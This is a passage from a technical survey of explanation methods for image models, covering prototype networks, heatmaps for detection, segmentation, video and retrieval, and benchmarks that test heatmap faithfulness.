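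| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

The enlarged grid did worse than both heatmap methods in every row. For ProtoTree, it was hardly better than a random map. For ProtoPNet on cropped birds, the gaps were small, probably because the bird fills the picture, so even a poor map mostly falls on it.

The rows are less comparable with one another. Xu-Darme and colleagues attribute ProtoTree's high values to the size of the area its matches depend on. With PRP, similarity fell below a fifth of its original value after about 2% of the pixels were blacked out for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, and after about 7% for ProtoTree. The different similarity formulas probably contribute too. If blacking out pixels moves a patch's squared distance from 0.01 to 0.16, similarity falls to 43% of its original value in ProtoPNet but to 86% in ProtoTree.

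A second test used outlines of the birds. It counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of it lay on the bird. The figures are again for prototypes and test photographs:

| Model | Enlarged grid | PRP | SmoothGrad × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 10.0% / 16.6% | 11.3% / 19.9% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.1% / 8.8% | 1.4% / 8.0% | 0.9% / 6.1% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 8.7% / 14.5% |

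A user of ProtoTree would therefore see background in about half of the matches on test photographs and might conclude that the model recognises birds by the branches around them. Xu-Darme and colleagues call this a false sense of bias. The outlines alone could not show that the impression is false, but PRP also did much better in the deletion test. Still, a patch with 10% of its area on the bird counts as relevant, so the result doesn't rule out that the model also uses the background.

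The proposed repair changes only the visualization, not the trained model. It takes the best-matching cell, applies PRP or SmoothGrad to that cell's similarity, keeps the top 2% of pixels and crops the photograph around them. The repair could also help ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet, which inherited ProtoPNet's code for drawing patches. But it adds a post-hoc heatmap, with all the doubts about such heatmaps, to a model that was supposed to do without one.

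### What looks alike to the network

Even a perfectly placed box does not show why the network rated two patches as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the network can rate patches as similar for reasons no person would see.

In their first experiment, they changed pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice, to make a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's stomach better than its head. They tested 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five most similar prototypes for each, and counted a success if at least one match moved to another place. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on altered images cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points.

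Neural networks are generally vulnerable to crafted noise, so the second experiment is more worrying for ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when a dataset comes from several sources. A ProtoPNet based on ResNet-34 was 82.14% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression but only 46.12% accurate on the originals. The network had evidently learned to use the compression marks as evidence of species. Its explanations still looked sensible, because they showed a bird's head next to a similar head.

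PRP would not solve this problem, because the compression marks are in the same pixels as the head. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a partial remedy, which is to change the colour or shape in a photograph and measure how much the similarity to each prototype changes. This can show, for example, that a match depends on colour, but only for properties that someone thought to test. In the JPEG experiment, adding compressed copies of images of all species to the training data also reduced the problem but did not remove it, and someone has to suspect the compression first.

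### How builders of these models have responded

Developers of later models have accepted part of the criticism. Wang, Chen and Carneiro (2023) call ProtoPNet a "grey-box" approach. Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, describe the enlarged grid as obviously flawed. They note that the smooth shading in the map probably comes from the enlargement, and that changing the background can move it. They show Grad-CAM maps beside it as an alternative.

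Other researchers changed the models. According to the same overview, PIP-Net trains on altered copies of each image to tie its prototypes to more meaningful content, and LucidPPN uses separate prototypes for colour and texture. LucidPPN addresses Hoffmann's objection more directly, since users at least learn which of the two properties matched. XAI4CV 2023 also included a video model with hierarchical prototypes.

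Research on these classifiers continues. Chaofan Chen, the first author of the ProtoPNet paper, gave the opening invited talk at the CVPR workshop XAI4CV in 2026. He presented a line of models that classify images by comparing them with learned examples, and described their use in medical imaging. The workshop's programme also lists HyperPG, by Li and colleagues, and DINO-QPM.

HyperPG replaces the distance between two vectors with the cosine of the angle between them. Each prototype has an anchor vector, a preferred cosine μ and a spread σ, and the similarity is highest for patches whose cosine with the anchor equals μ. If μ is 1, the best match points in the same direction as the anchor, and if μ is lower, the best matches form a ring around it. Li and colleagues value the ring because one prototype can cover many directions, but it also makes it harder to justify the claim that "this looks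 like that". With an anchor of (0, 0, 1) and μ = 0, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) both match perfectly although they point in opposite directions. Li and colleagues claim no loss of interpretability, but support this only with a visual comparison of example pictures.

Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) do not use prototypes in *DINO-QPM*. They call the interpretability of prototype models "deceiving" because nothing makes the network's measure of similarity match a person's, citing Hoffmann and colleagues among others. They keep DINOv2 fixed and train a small network to turn its patch tokens into feature maps. An optimisation step then selects 50 features for the whole dataset and assigns five to each class, all with a weight of 1. A class's score is the sum of the averages of its five feature maps. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird, for example, share four of their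 five features, so a user can concentrate on the one that differs. For Brewer's blackbird, that feature marks the beak.

On average, 95.0% of DINO-QPM's map lay on the bird, compared with 42.6% for a Grad-CAM map of an ordinary classifier on DINOv2. Zimmermann and colleagues rightly call this measure plausibility, since a variant that classified from the class token scored 99.2% without using the displayed maps to classify.

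The maps determine DINO-QPM's score, but attention has already mixed information between the patches. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a larger DINOv2 gave lower accuracy because its patch tokens contained too little information about the whole image. If so, the method works best when a token on the beak also describes the rest of the bird, which makes a bright spot on the beak weaker evidence that the beak determined the classification.

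### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

These are accuracies on the bird dataset, in per cent. The studies prepared their images and trained their networks differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Source and model | Base network | Interpretable model | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ProtoPNet | VGG19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| Same | ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
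| Same | ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| Same | DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Li and colleagues, HyperPG | ResNet-50 | 74.3 | 79.2 |
| Same | DenseNet-121 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Same | ViT-B/16 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, DINO-QPM | DINOv2 | 88.3 | 87.9 |

On cropped images of birds, ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and with VGG19 it gained accuracy. Chen and colleagues reached 84.8% on the same images by adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets, but the user must then look through up to 30 prototypes per species. On full photographs, single ProtoPNets were only 72.7% to 75.7% accurate.

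HyperPG lost about five points. It did far better than the original distance-based prototypes in the same study, but those reached only 33.6% on DenseNet-121, compared with the 80.2% that Chen and colleagues had reported. The training set-up may explain much of HyperPG's lead. Plain cosine prototypes, without the ring, came within four points of HyperPG on all three base networks.

Of the three designs here, only DINO-QPM matches an ordinary classifier on a modern vision transformer. It led by 0.4 points on birds and by more on Stanford Cars, 94.0% to 91.7%. But the ordinary classifier was a single linear layer on the class token. The original DINOv2 evaluation used outputs from up to four layers and reported higher accuracy, so DINO-QPM's lead on birds might disappear against a stronger classifier.

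## Explaining detection, segmentation, video and retrieval, 2019 to 2023

A classifier gives the whole photograph one husky score, and a husky heatmap explains that score. A segmentation network gives every pixel its own husky score. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with class scores and four coordinates, so two detected huskies produce two husky scores and eight coordinates. To use any of the earlier methods on segmentation networks or detectors, a researcher first has to choose a number to explain, and the heatmap depends on that choice.

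| Task | Output | Number to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Class scores for every pixel | One class's scores, added up or averaged over a region |
| Detection | Boxes with class scores and coordinates | The class score of one box, or one of its coordinates |
| Video classification | Class scores for a clip | One class score, traced to places and moments |
| Retrieval | Stored images in order of similarity | The distance between the query and one result |

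A classifier's heatmap is useful mostly because it shows where the object is, which segmentation networks and detectors already do in their output. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) point out that heatmaps for these networks often just resemble the predicted mask or box. Asking what outside the object affected the prediction is usually more informative.

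### The surroundings that a label needs

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, presented a method for this at the ICCV workshop. Grid saliency leaves the object visible and covers everything else with a constant colour. It then searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the scores of the object's pixels:

minimise λ‖M‖₁ + ‖R ⊙ max(0, f_c(x) − f_c(x_M))‖₁ / ‖R‖₁

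R marks the object's pixels, and f_c(x) gives each pixel's score for class c in the photograph x. The image x_M contains the object and the surroundings that the mask M restores. The first term penalizes the restored area, and the second is the average shortfall in the object's scores.

Suppose every pixel of the husky scores 8 in the full photograph and 5 on a plain background, and restoring one of the 16 blocks of background, a patch of snow, raises the scores to 7.9. The search minimizes the drop in score plus a penalty of 0.05 per restored block. This total is 3 for the dog alone, 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 with the block of snow, and 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 for the full photograph, so the search keeps only that block. If the dog scored 8 on the plain background, the mask would be empty, because the label would not depend on the surroundings.

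Hoyer and colleagues tested the method against a known answer by placing handwritten digits on backgrounds with one texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. In the training images for each network, one digit always appeared with a particular texture. The networks segmented that digit worse on images without this link, which confirmed that they had learned it. The researchers then measured what fraction of the heatmap outside the digit fell on the half with the linked texture. Grid saliency scored above 0.9. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, adapted to explain the average score within the digit, scored about 0.5, no better than guessing.

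This is good evidence that grid saliency can find a bias, but this bias was easy to find because the texture filled half the image and the mask had only 16 blocks.

They also applied the method to 500 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. When the network labelled riders correctly, 22% of the marked context lay on bicycles. When it mistook riders for pedestrians, only 10% did, and the share on buildings rose from 11% to 24%. For pedestrians, the bicycle share was 3% when the label was correct and 18% when the network mistook them for riders. These differences are consistent with the network using bicycles to recognise riders. But they also depend on what the photographs show, since there is less bicycle to mark when a rider's bicycle is behind a car.

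More direct evidence comes from a photograph in which the network labelled a cow on a road as a horse. Grid saliency marked part of the surroundings, and when Hoyer and colleagues removed the surroundings, the network labelled the cow correctly. They attribute the error to training images in which horses stood on roads more often than cows did, but this is a single example.

### Class activation maps for one region

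Grad-CAM needs a single score, so its segmentation version, Seg-Grad-CAM, adds up the class scores of the chosen pixels. In *Seg-XRes-CAM*, a paper from XAI4CV 2023, Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau criticise Seg-Grad-CAM for ignoring spatial information when it explains one region of a segmentation.

The problem arises because Seg-Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map. Suppose a photograph shows two huskies, and a feature map has just two cells, one for each dog, both with the value 4. For the left dog's label, the gradient is 1 in the left dog's cell and 0 in the right dog's. The average is 0.5, so Seg-Grad-CAM gives both dogs a value of 2, even though the right dog had no effect on the left dog's label. HiResCAM, a method for classifiers that inspired Seg-XRes-CAM, instead multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives the left dog 4 and the right dog 0.

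The flaw follows from the formula, so it needs no experiment, but the corrected map still has Grad-CAM's other weaknesses.

*Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (Rheude, 2023), presented at a medical-imaging workshop that October, also adapted HiResCAM to segmentation. Choosing which layer to use remained difficult. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) reported that class activation maps from the final layers of a U-Net, a common segmentation network, were uninformative because the features there were sparse and varied little.

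### Heatmaps for the edges of a box

Early work on detectors mostly explained the class score of a box. For example, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) presents D-RISE, which adapts the random masks of RISE to detectors. The paper reports that gradient methods gave poor saliency maps when applied to a detection's probability.

*ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023), an XAI4CV paper, uses gradients to explain both the class and the coordinates of a box, with SmoothGrad's averaging to reduce the noise. It produces five heatmaps for each box, one for the class and one for each of the four edges. The left edge is a number, x_min, so it has a gradient just as a class score does. If that gradient is 30 at a pixel, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 moves the edge about 0.3 pixels to the right.

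Averaging is harder for a detector than for a classifier, because each noisy copy of the photograph produces a new list of boxes. Gwon and Howell use 20 copies and treat two boxes as the same object if their intersection over union is at least 0.7. A 100-by-100-pixel box that shifts sideways by 10 pixels still matches, because its intersection over union with the original is 9,000/11,000, or 0.82. A 20-pixel shift lowers the value to 0.67, and the match fails.

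They tested the maps on two detectors, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, using COCO photographs and only detections with a class score above 0.9. They divided the hand-drawn outline of each object into thirds and measured how much of the left-edge map lay in the left third, then did the equivalent for the other edges. They describe the overlap as significant but show it only in plots.

This test measures plausibility. If a detector used the edge of a shadow beside a husky to place the left side of the dog's box, a faithful map would mark the shadow and score badly. Covering the marked pixels and measuring how far that side of the box moves would be a more direct test of faithfulness. The restriction to confident detections also excludes many of the misplaced boxes that Gwon and Howell cite as a reason to explain coordinates.

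### Concepts behind a detection

L-CRP, published by Dreyer and colleagues at the CVPR workshops in 2023, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to split an object's heatmap into separate maps for the channels of a hidden layer. It treats each channel as a concept. For segmentation, the calculation starts with a relevance of 1 at every pixel where the chosen class has the highest score, and 0 elsewhere. For detection, it starts with the class score of one box. Unlike ODSmoothGrad, L-CRP does not use the box's coordinates.

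To map a single concept c, the method sets the relevance of all other channels in the layer to zero before continuing towards the pixels:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) δ_jc R_j

Here z_ij / z_j is unit i's share of the input to unit j, as in the ordinary rule, and δ_jc is 1 if unit j belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a detector finds a frisbee with a score of 10. The method divides this score among the channels in a layer, giving a relevance of 6 to a channel that responds to discs, 3 to one that responds to dogs and 1 to one that responds to grass. If it then traces only the dog channel's relevance back to the photograph, it assigns most of those 3 units to pixels that show a dog. To help people name a channel, the method shows them crops from the images in which that channel was most relevant.

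Dreyer and colleagues tested the ranking of channels by switching them off in order of relevance and measuring the fall in the object's score. These are some of the results, where higher is better and only figures in the same column are comparable:

| Ranking by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-γ | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| LRP-ε | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
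| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Highest activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |

The first two networks segment images and the other two detect objects. Ranking channels by activation did worst on all four, as expected, since a channel can respond strongly to a horse's rider without affecting the horse's label. Ranking by relevance did not consistently beat ranking by gradient, which was clearly best on DeepLabV3+. Dreyer and colleagues prefer LRP-γ as a compromise because its explanations are less noisy. Even so, on YOLOv6 a user would need an average of 17.8% of a layer's channels to account for 80% of the relevance, or about 91 concepts in a layer with 512 channels.

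They then used the maps to look for bias. A concept's context score is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object, averaged over images. A concept with 3 of its 4 units of positive relevance outside the object scores 0.75. The score has to be calculated separately for each class because the same concept can be part of the object in one class and part of the background in another. One channel in YOLOv6 responded to a wavy texture found in the blankets on beds and the feathers of birds, but also in the water around boats.

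To check the context scores, they altered the backgrounds and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. These changes correlated with the scores at between 0.55 and 0.80, depending on the network. The correlation is weaker support than it seems, because both quantities come from the same relevance calculation and neither measures the network's output.

The frisbee example provides better evidence. Concepts with dog features were relevant to YOLOv6's frisbee detections, and when Dreyer and colleagues removed the dog from a photograph and filled in the area, the network no longer detected the frisbee. The edit might have damaged the picture in some other way, so they also switched off the network's dog channels on unaltered photographs. The frisbee score, before conversion to a probability, fell by about 6% when a dog was present and did not change significantly when there was none.

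The bias was therefore real, since the channels mattered only when a dog was present, but it was modest. A 6% fall would make the network miss only frisbees that it already barely detected.

Switching off "person" channels affected surfboard detection more than switching off "surfboard" channels affected person detection. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard, so the network was more likely to learn to use people to detect surfboards than the reverse.

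### Places and moments in a video

Many video networks use filters that cover a small area across several frames, so an explanation of the class score has to show both where and when the evidence appeared. These networks also progressively merge neighbouring frames, which makes a heatmap from a late layer coarse in time as well as in space.

*Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues, 2019) traces a class back through the layers of a video recognition network. The method multiplies each channel's average activation by its weight for the class, rescales the products to run from 0 to 1, and keeps the channels above a threshold. It then uses the filter weights of those channels to select channels in the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer. For example, if three channels have activations of 2, 1 and 4 and class weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the products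 are 3, 0.5 and 0.8. Rescaling turns them into 1, 0 and 0.12, so a threshold of 0.6 keeps only the first channel. The selected channels form a tree, and the user sees where and when each one was active.

The printed threshold formula would keep every channel, because it selects all positive values of a function that is always positive. But the text makes the intention clear.

Stergiou and colleagues applied the method to six networks and five datasets, but they measured only running times, which ranged from 21 to 70 milliseconds for about three layers. The rest of the evidence is pictures. In one kitchen video, a network classified "insert" as "put", and the maps for the two actions were nearly identical. They concluded that the network distinguishes the actions using channels below the threshold, which would mean that the explanation omitted the channels that led to the mistake.

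*Hierarchical Explanations for Video Action Recognition* (Gulshad, Long and van Noord, XAI4CV 2023) introduces HIPE, a network that classifies video clips using prototypes, as ProtoPNet does with photographs. Each prototype is a small area of a training video over a short time. HIPE also has prototypes for broader categories, so the explanation for "rafting" can include matches for "water sports" and "sports". It places clips and actions in a hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits hierarchies of categories, and chooses the action nearest to the clip.

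These are accuracies for single clips, in per cent. "Same group" also counts an answer as correct if it belongs to the same parent category:

| Model | UCF-101, action | UCF-101, same group | ActivityNet, action | ActivityNet, same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 3D network | 83.34 | 89.73 | 49.99 | 51.59 |
| ProtoPNet for video | 78.30 | 85.92 | 46.06 | 47.74 |
| HIPE | 80.40 | 89.30 | 46.26 | 48.93 |

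HIPE recovers some of the accuracy lost by using prototypes on UCF-101, but hardly any on ActivityNet when only the exact action counts as correct. Gulshad and colleagues present the smaller drop in accuracy as verifying that the method is faithful, but accuracy cannot verify this because a network can predict correctly for reasons its explanation does not show.

The evidence for the explanations themselves is again pictures. In one cycling video, HIPE matched tyres and handlebars in the clips it classified correctly, but grass and barriers in clips it misclassified as horse riding or horse racing. For those clips, it still predicted the correct broader category, "riding sports". Like ProtoPNet, HIPE draws its matches by enlarging a coarse grid, but in time as well as space, so the pictures may mark the wrong pixels.

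More recent work has moved towards named concepts. *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification* (Jeyakumar and Kaplan, 2022) took concepts from short explanations that crowd workers wrote for videos. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) instead used a vision-language model to find concepts for objects and actions in the training videos. Its network, MoTIF, scores each concept over time and applies attention to each concept's scores separately. A user can see, for example, that "paddle in water" recurred throughout a rowing video, which a single score for the whole video would hide.

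Knab and colleagues report that their method outperforms concept bottlenecks that ignore timing and comes closer to the performance of the strongest ordinary video networks. Leakage may still be a problem because a sequence of scores can carry even more unnamed information than a single score.

### Why a search returned this image

An image-retrieval system turns each image into a vector and returns the stored images whose vectors are closest to the query's. There may be no classes, so an explanation has to account for the distance between two images. *Explainability for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Dong, Collins and Hoogs, 2019), a four-page CVPR workshop paper, addressed the difficulty users have in relating these distances to objects in the scene.

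One method for explaining image retrieval covers parts of an image with a sliding window and maps how the image's distance from the query changes. If a husky photograph is at a distance of 2 from the query, and covering the dog's head raises this to 5, the head made the two images more similar. If covering the snow lowers it to 1.5, the snow made them less similar. Because the distances depend on the query, the same photograph can have a different heatmap for each one.

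According to XAITK's software documentation, *Similarity Based Saliency Maps*, the map for two images stays the same as long as the network that produces the vectors does not change. So if a system reorders results after a user marks some as relevant, and learns the new ranking from the same vectors, the map cannot explain why an image moved up the list.

Later work from the same company, Kitware, added measurements. *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Vasu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compared how well people performed a search task with and without explanations. *X-MIR* (Hu, Vasu and Hoogs, 2022) introduced quantitative tests for retrieval heatmaps on images of chest X-rays and skin lesions, so researchers no longer had to compare the maps by eye.

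*Are They the Same Picture?* (2024) applies concept bottlenecks to retrieval. Users can correct a concept the network got wrong, which changes the search vector. If changing "grey fur" to "white fur" doesn't change the results, that concept had little effect on the search.

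## Testing heatmaps against a known answer, 2023

A heatmap that marks the snow behind a husky may be faithful if the network relies on snow, so overlap with the dog's outline measures only plausibility. A heatmap that marks only part of an object may also be faithful.

*Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025), a position paper from the ICCV workshops, describes class activation maps that highlight an aeroplane's wings but miss its body. The paper is concerned with using such maps instead of hand-drawn outlines to train a segmentation network, and for that purpose the gaps are a fault. But it also notes that networks trained only on class labels tend to focus on small, conspicuous parts. If a network recognises aeroplanes by their wings alone, and the wings fill 30% of the outline, a perfectly faithful map has an overlap score of 0.3, while a map that fills in the whole aeroplane scores 1.

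### Planting the answer

Researchers can test heatmaps by designing a task for which they know beforehand what the network has to use. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this by modifying existing datasets. In a simple version, researchers shuffle the labels of dog photographs and stamp a small square on each one, red for one label and blue for the other. If a network trained on these photographs can predict the new labels of photographs it hasn't seen, it must be using the square, because nothing else predicts them. A heatmap that marks the dog's face is then wrong, even if it looks sensible. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found several deficiencies in the methods they tested, which included heatmaps and attention weights.

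*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) had used less demanding tests, which require only that a feature matter more to one network than to another, or more in one image than in another. For example, a dog should matter more to a network that names animals than to one that names landscapes. This relative importance is easier to guarantee than an exact value, but a method can rank features correctly while badly misjudging how much each one matters.

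*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs models with synthetic data to test how methods handle specific kinds of behaviour, much as programmers test single functions of a program. The tests also exposed an implementation discrepancy in a popular library that inspecting the heatmaps by eye would not have revealed.

### Mosaics

In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) built a test from ordinary photographs and networks. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes, and used each method to explain the target class. The Focus score is the share of the map's positive relevance that falls on the two target photographs. The average score is 0.5 for a map that doesn't depend on the target class, because the target photographs fill half the mosaic.

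At XAI4CV 2023, Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues (2023), in *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, extended the evaluation to a confusion matrix, the table of true and false positives and negatives that researchers use to assess classifiers. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) fills the four cells of such a matrix from mosaics, using negative relevance as well as positive. Suppose the target class is "husky" and a heatmap assigns these amounts:

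| Photograph | Positive relevance | Negative relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 40 (true positive) | 5 (false negative) |
| Husky | 30 (true positive) | 5 (false negative) |
| Wolf | 20 (false positive) | 10 (true negative) |
| School bus | 10 (false positive) | 20 (true negative) |

The precision is 70/100, or 0.7, which is also the Focus score. The recall is 70/80, or 0.875, and the accuracy is (70 + 30)/140, or 0.71. These extra measures only make sense for methods that produce negative relevance. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so its recall is 1 whenever any of its relevance falls on the huskies, even if nearly all of it falls on the bus.

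All these scores depend on the assumption that evidence for a class appears mainly in photographs of that class. The wolf in the example has pointed ears and thick fur, which may well raise the network's husky score, so a faithful map would mark them and score lower. A sled beside one of the huskies might lower the husky score, but the matrix would count its negative relevance as an error.

Arias-Duart and colleagues used this weakness to look for bias in the network by examining the errors. If the husky network relies on snow and the mosaic contains a goat in the snow, a faithful map will mark the goat's photograph too, which helps reveal the bias. But a method that highlights dogs whatever the network does would get a higher Focus score than the faithful map. The mosaic therefore doesn't fully distinguish a bad map from a bad network, even when several methods explain the same network.

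The mosaic also doesn't test which parts of a photograph the heatmap highlights. A map that covers both husky photographs evenly scores 1, even though it doesn't show whether the network used the fur or the snow. The mosaic's advantage over grey squares is that it keeps every photograph intact and at its normal size, although the network never saw four scenes at once during training.

The 2021 study tested six methods on three convolutional networks and four datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM were consistently reliable. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produced maps that hardly depended on the class. Grad-CAM tended to score higher when the two target photographs were next to each other, so the researchers placed them at random.

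### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) used computer-generated images of birds instead of photographs in *FunnyBirds*, a paper from the main ICCV conference. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations, and picked 50 of them as species. A program renders each bird from varying viewpoints, with random lighting and random background objects. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A person who knew the species classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

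The program can render the same bird without its beak, leaving no grey hole in the image. The training images also included birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that the remaining parts allowed, so the network had been trained on images like this. Other removal tests either show networks damaged pictures or retrain the networks after removing pixels, and Hesse and colleagues avoided both problems.

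They turned each heatmap into a score per part by adding up its values there, and applied these tests:

| Quality | Test |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Keeping only the marked parts should preserve the predicted species |
| Completeness | Removing the marked parts should change it |
| Completeness | The marked parts should cover a set that is enough to identify the species |
| Completeness | Parts and background objects that hardly affect the score should stay unmarked |
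| Correctness | The order of the parts should match how far the score falls when each is removed |
| Contrastivity | The map for another species should favour the parts that this species shares with the bird |

Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, feet and eyes lowers the score by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 respectively, and the heatmap ranks them in the order wings, beak, tail, eyes, feet. Two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.8. Hesse and colleagues rescale correlations to run from 0 to 1, which gives a correctness of 0.9.

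These are the averages of the three qualities for some of the 24 combinations of method and network:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Chefer and colleagues | – | – | 0.86 |

Grad-CAM leads on VGG16 but is well behind integrated gradients on ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. RISE beats gradient × input on VGG16 and the vision transformer, but not on ResNet-50. Some of the gaps are too small to matter, since training the same network twice changed the average by up to 0.039. Grad-CAM's drop of 0.17 between VGG16 and ResNet-50 is much larger than that.

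The average is also unfair to some methods because it assigns zero to any quality that Hesse and colleagues could not measure. LIME, for example, scores only 0.30 on the vision transformer despite a completeness of 0.90. They doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods, and the scores for separate qualities are indeed more informative. Correctness was generally weak, as the maps often found the parts that mattered but ranked them poorly. The highest correctness score was 0.79, for RISE on the vision transformer, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58. Grad-CAM's 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.1.

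The correctness test assumes that each part has its own separate effect. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one changes little, and a reasonable heatmap that marks both gets a low score. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that real networks need not treat parts separately, but argue that heatmaps give each region its own importance anyway. They also suggest that coarse methods such as Grad-CAM may have scored worse because the parts are small. The networks also learned from simple renderings, with training designed for the test, so the ranking may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

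Because the program records where every part is, researchers can also use the dataset to test other explanations. Of 1,000 image patches that ProtoPNet matched to prototypes, only 510 shared a part with the prototype's patch, and 26.3% touched no part of the bird. This agrees with the criticism of ProtoPNet's enlarged grid, and the test doesn't require anyone to judge the pictures by eye.

### When the tests disagree

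Integrated gradients did poorly on the mosaics in the Focus study, where its maps hardly depended on the class. But it did well on FunnyBirds, where its contrastivity for ResNet-50 was 0.98, compared with 0.78 for Grad-CAM.

Much of this conflict may come from the treatment of negative values. Suppose each photograph has two pixels, which score 5 and −1 in husky photographs and 5 and −5 in the others. The scores add up to 4 for a husky and 0 for anything else, so the map depends on the class. But Focus sets negative values to zero, which leaves a total of 5 in both cases and gives a Focus score of 0.5, no better than guessing. FunnyBirds adds up the signed values in each part. When Hesse and colleagues used absolute values instead, the contrastivity of integrated gradients fell from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on the vision transformer. Blurring also lets positive and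 negative values cancel, which may be why it helped integrated gradients so much in the grid test described with the gradient methods.

Tests without a planted answer also often give conflicting results. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared many measures and concluded that the measures seem to capture different underlying concepts. Results on one dataset did not always hold on another, and methods with attractive theoretical properties did not always outperform methods that needed less computation. They recommend running a benchmark for each use instead of looking for one method that is best for every use.

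A single faithfulness measure can also disagree with itself from photograph to photograph. Gomez and Mouchère (2023) quantified the reliability of such benchmarks with Krippendorff's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether several raters agree:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If Grad-CAM scores better on half the photographs and RISE on the other half, one may still have a higher average, but a low alpha shows that the choice between them is close to arbitrary. Gomez and Mouchère improved the reliability by including altered images in training and using a loss that makes networks less overconfident. As with FunnyBirds, the more reliable result then applies to a specially trained network, so the method can't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

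### An impossibility theorem

Better tests cannot help if a heatmap doesn't contain the answer to the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model.

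A single input is enough to see the difficulty. Let x be the brightness of the snow, with 0 for the baseline and 1 for the photograph, and compare two models:

A(x) = 0.5x

B(x) = 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1.5 − x

A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 for the photograph, so integrated gradients gives the snow a score of 0.5 in both cases. But slightly brighter snow would raise A's output and lower B's, and a user who knows only the score cannot tell which will happen.

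Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any attribution and any behaviour near a photograph, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. A test that uses only the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls nearby can therefore do no better than random guessing. This theorem is stronger than the claim that some different models share an attribution, which they concede everyone would expect. Models that behave identically near a photograph can also receive very different attributions for it.

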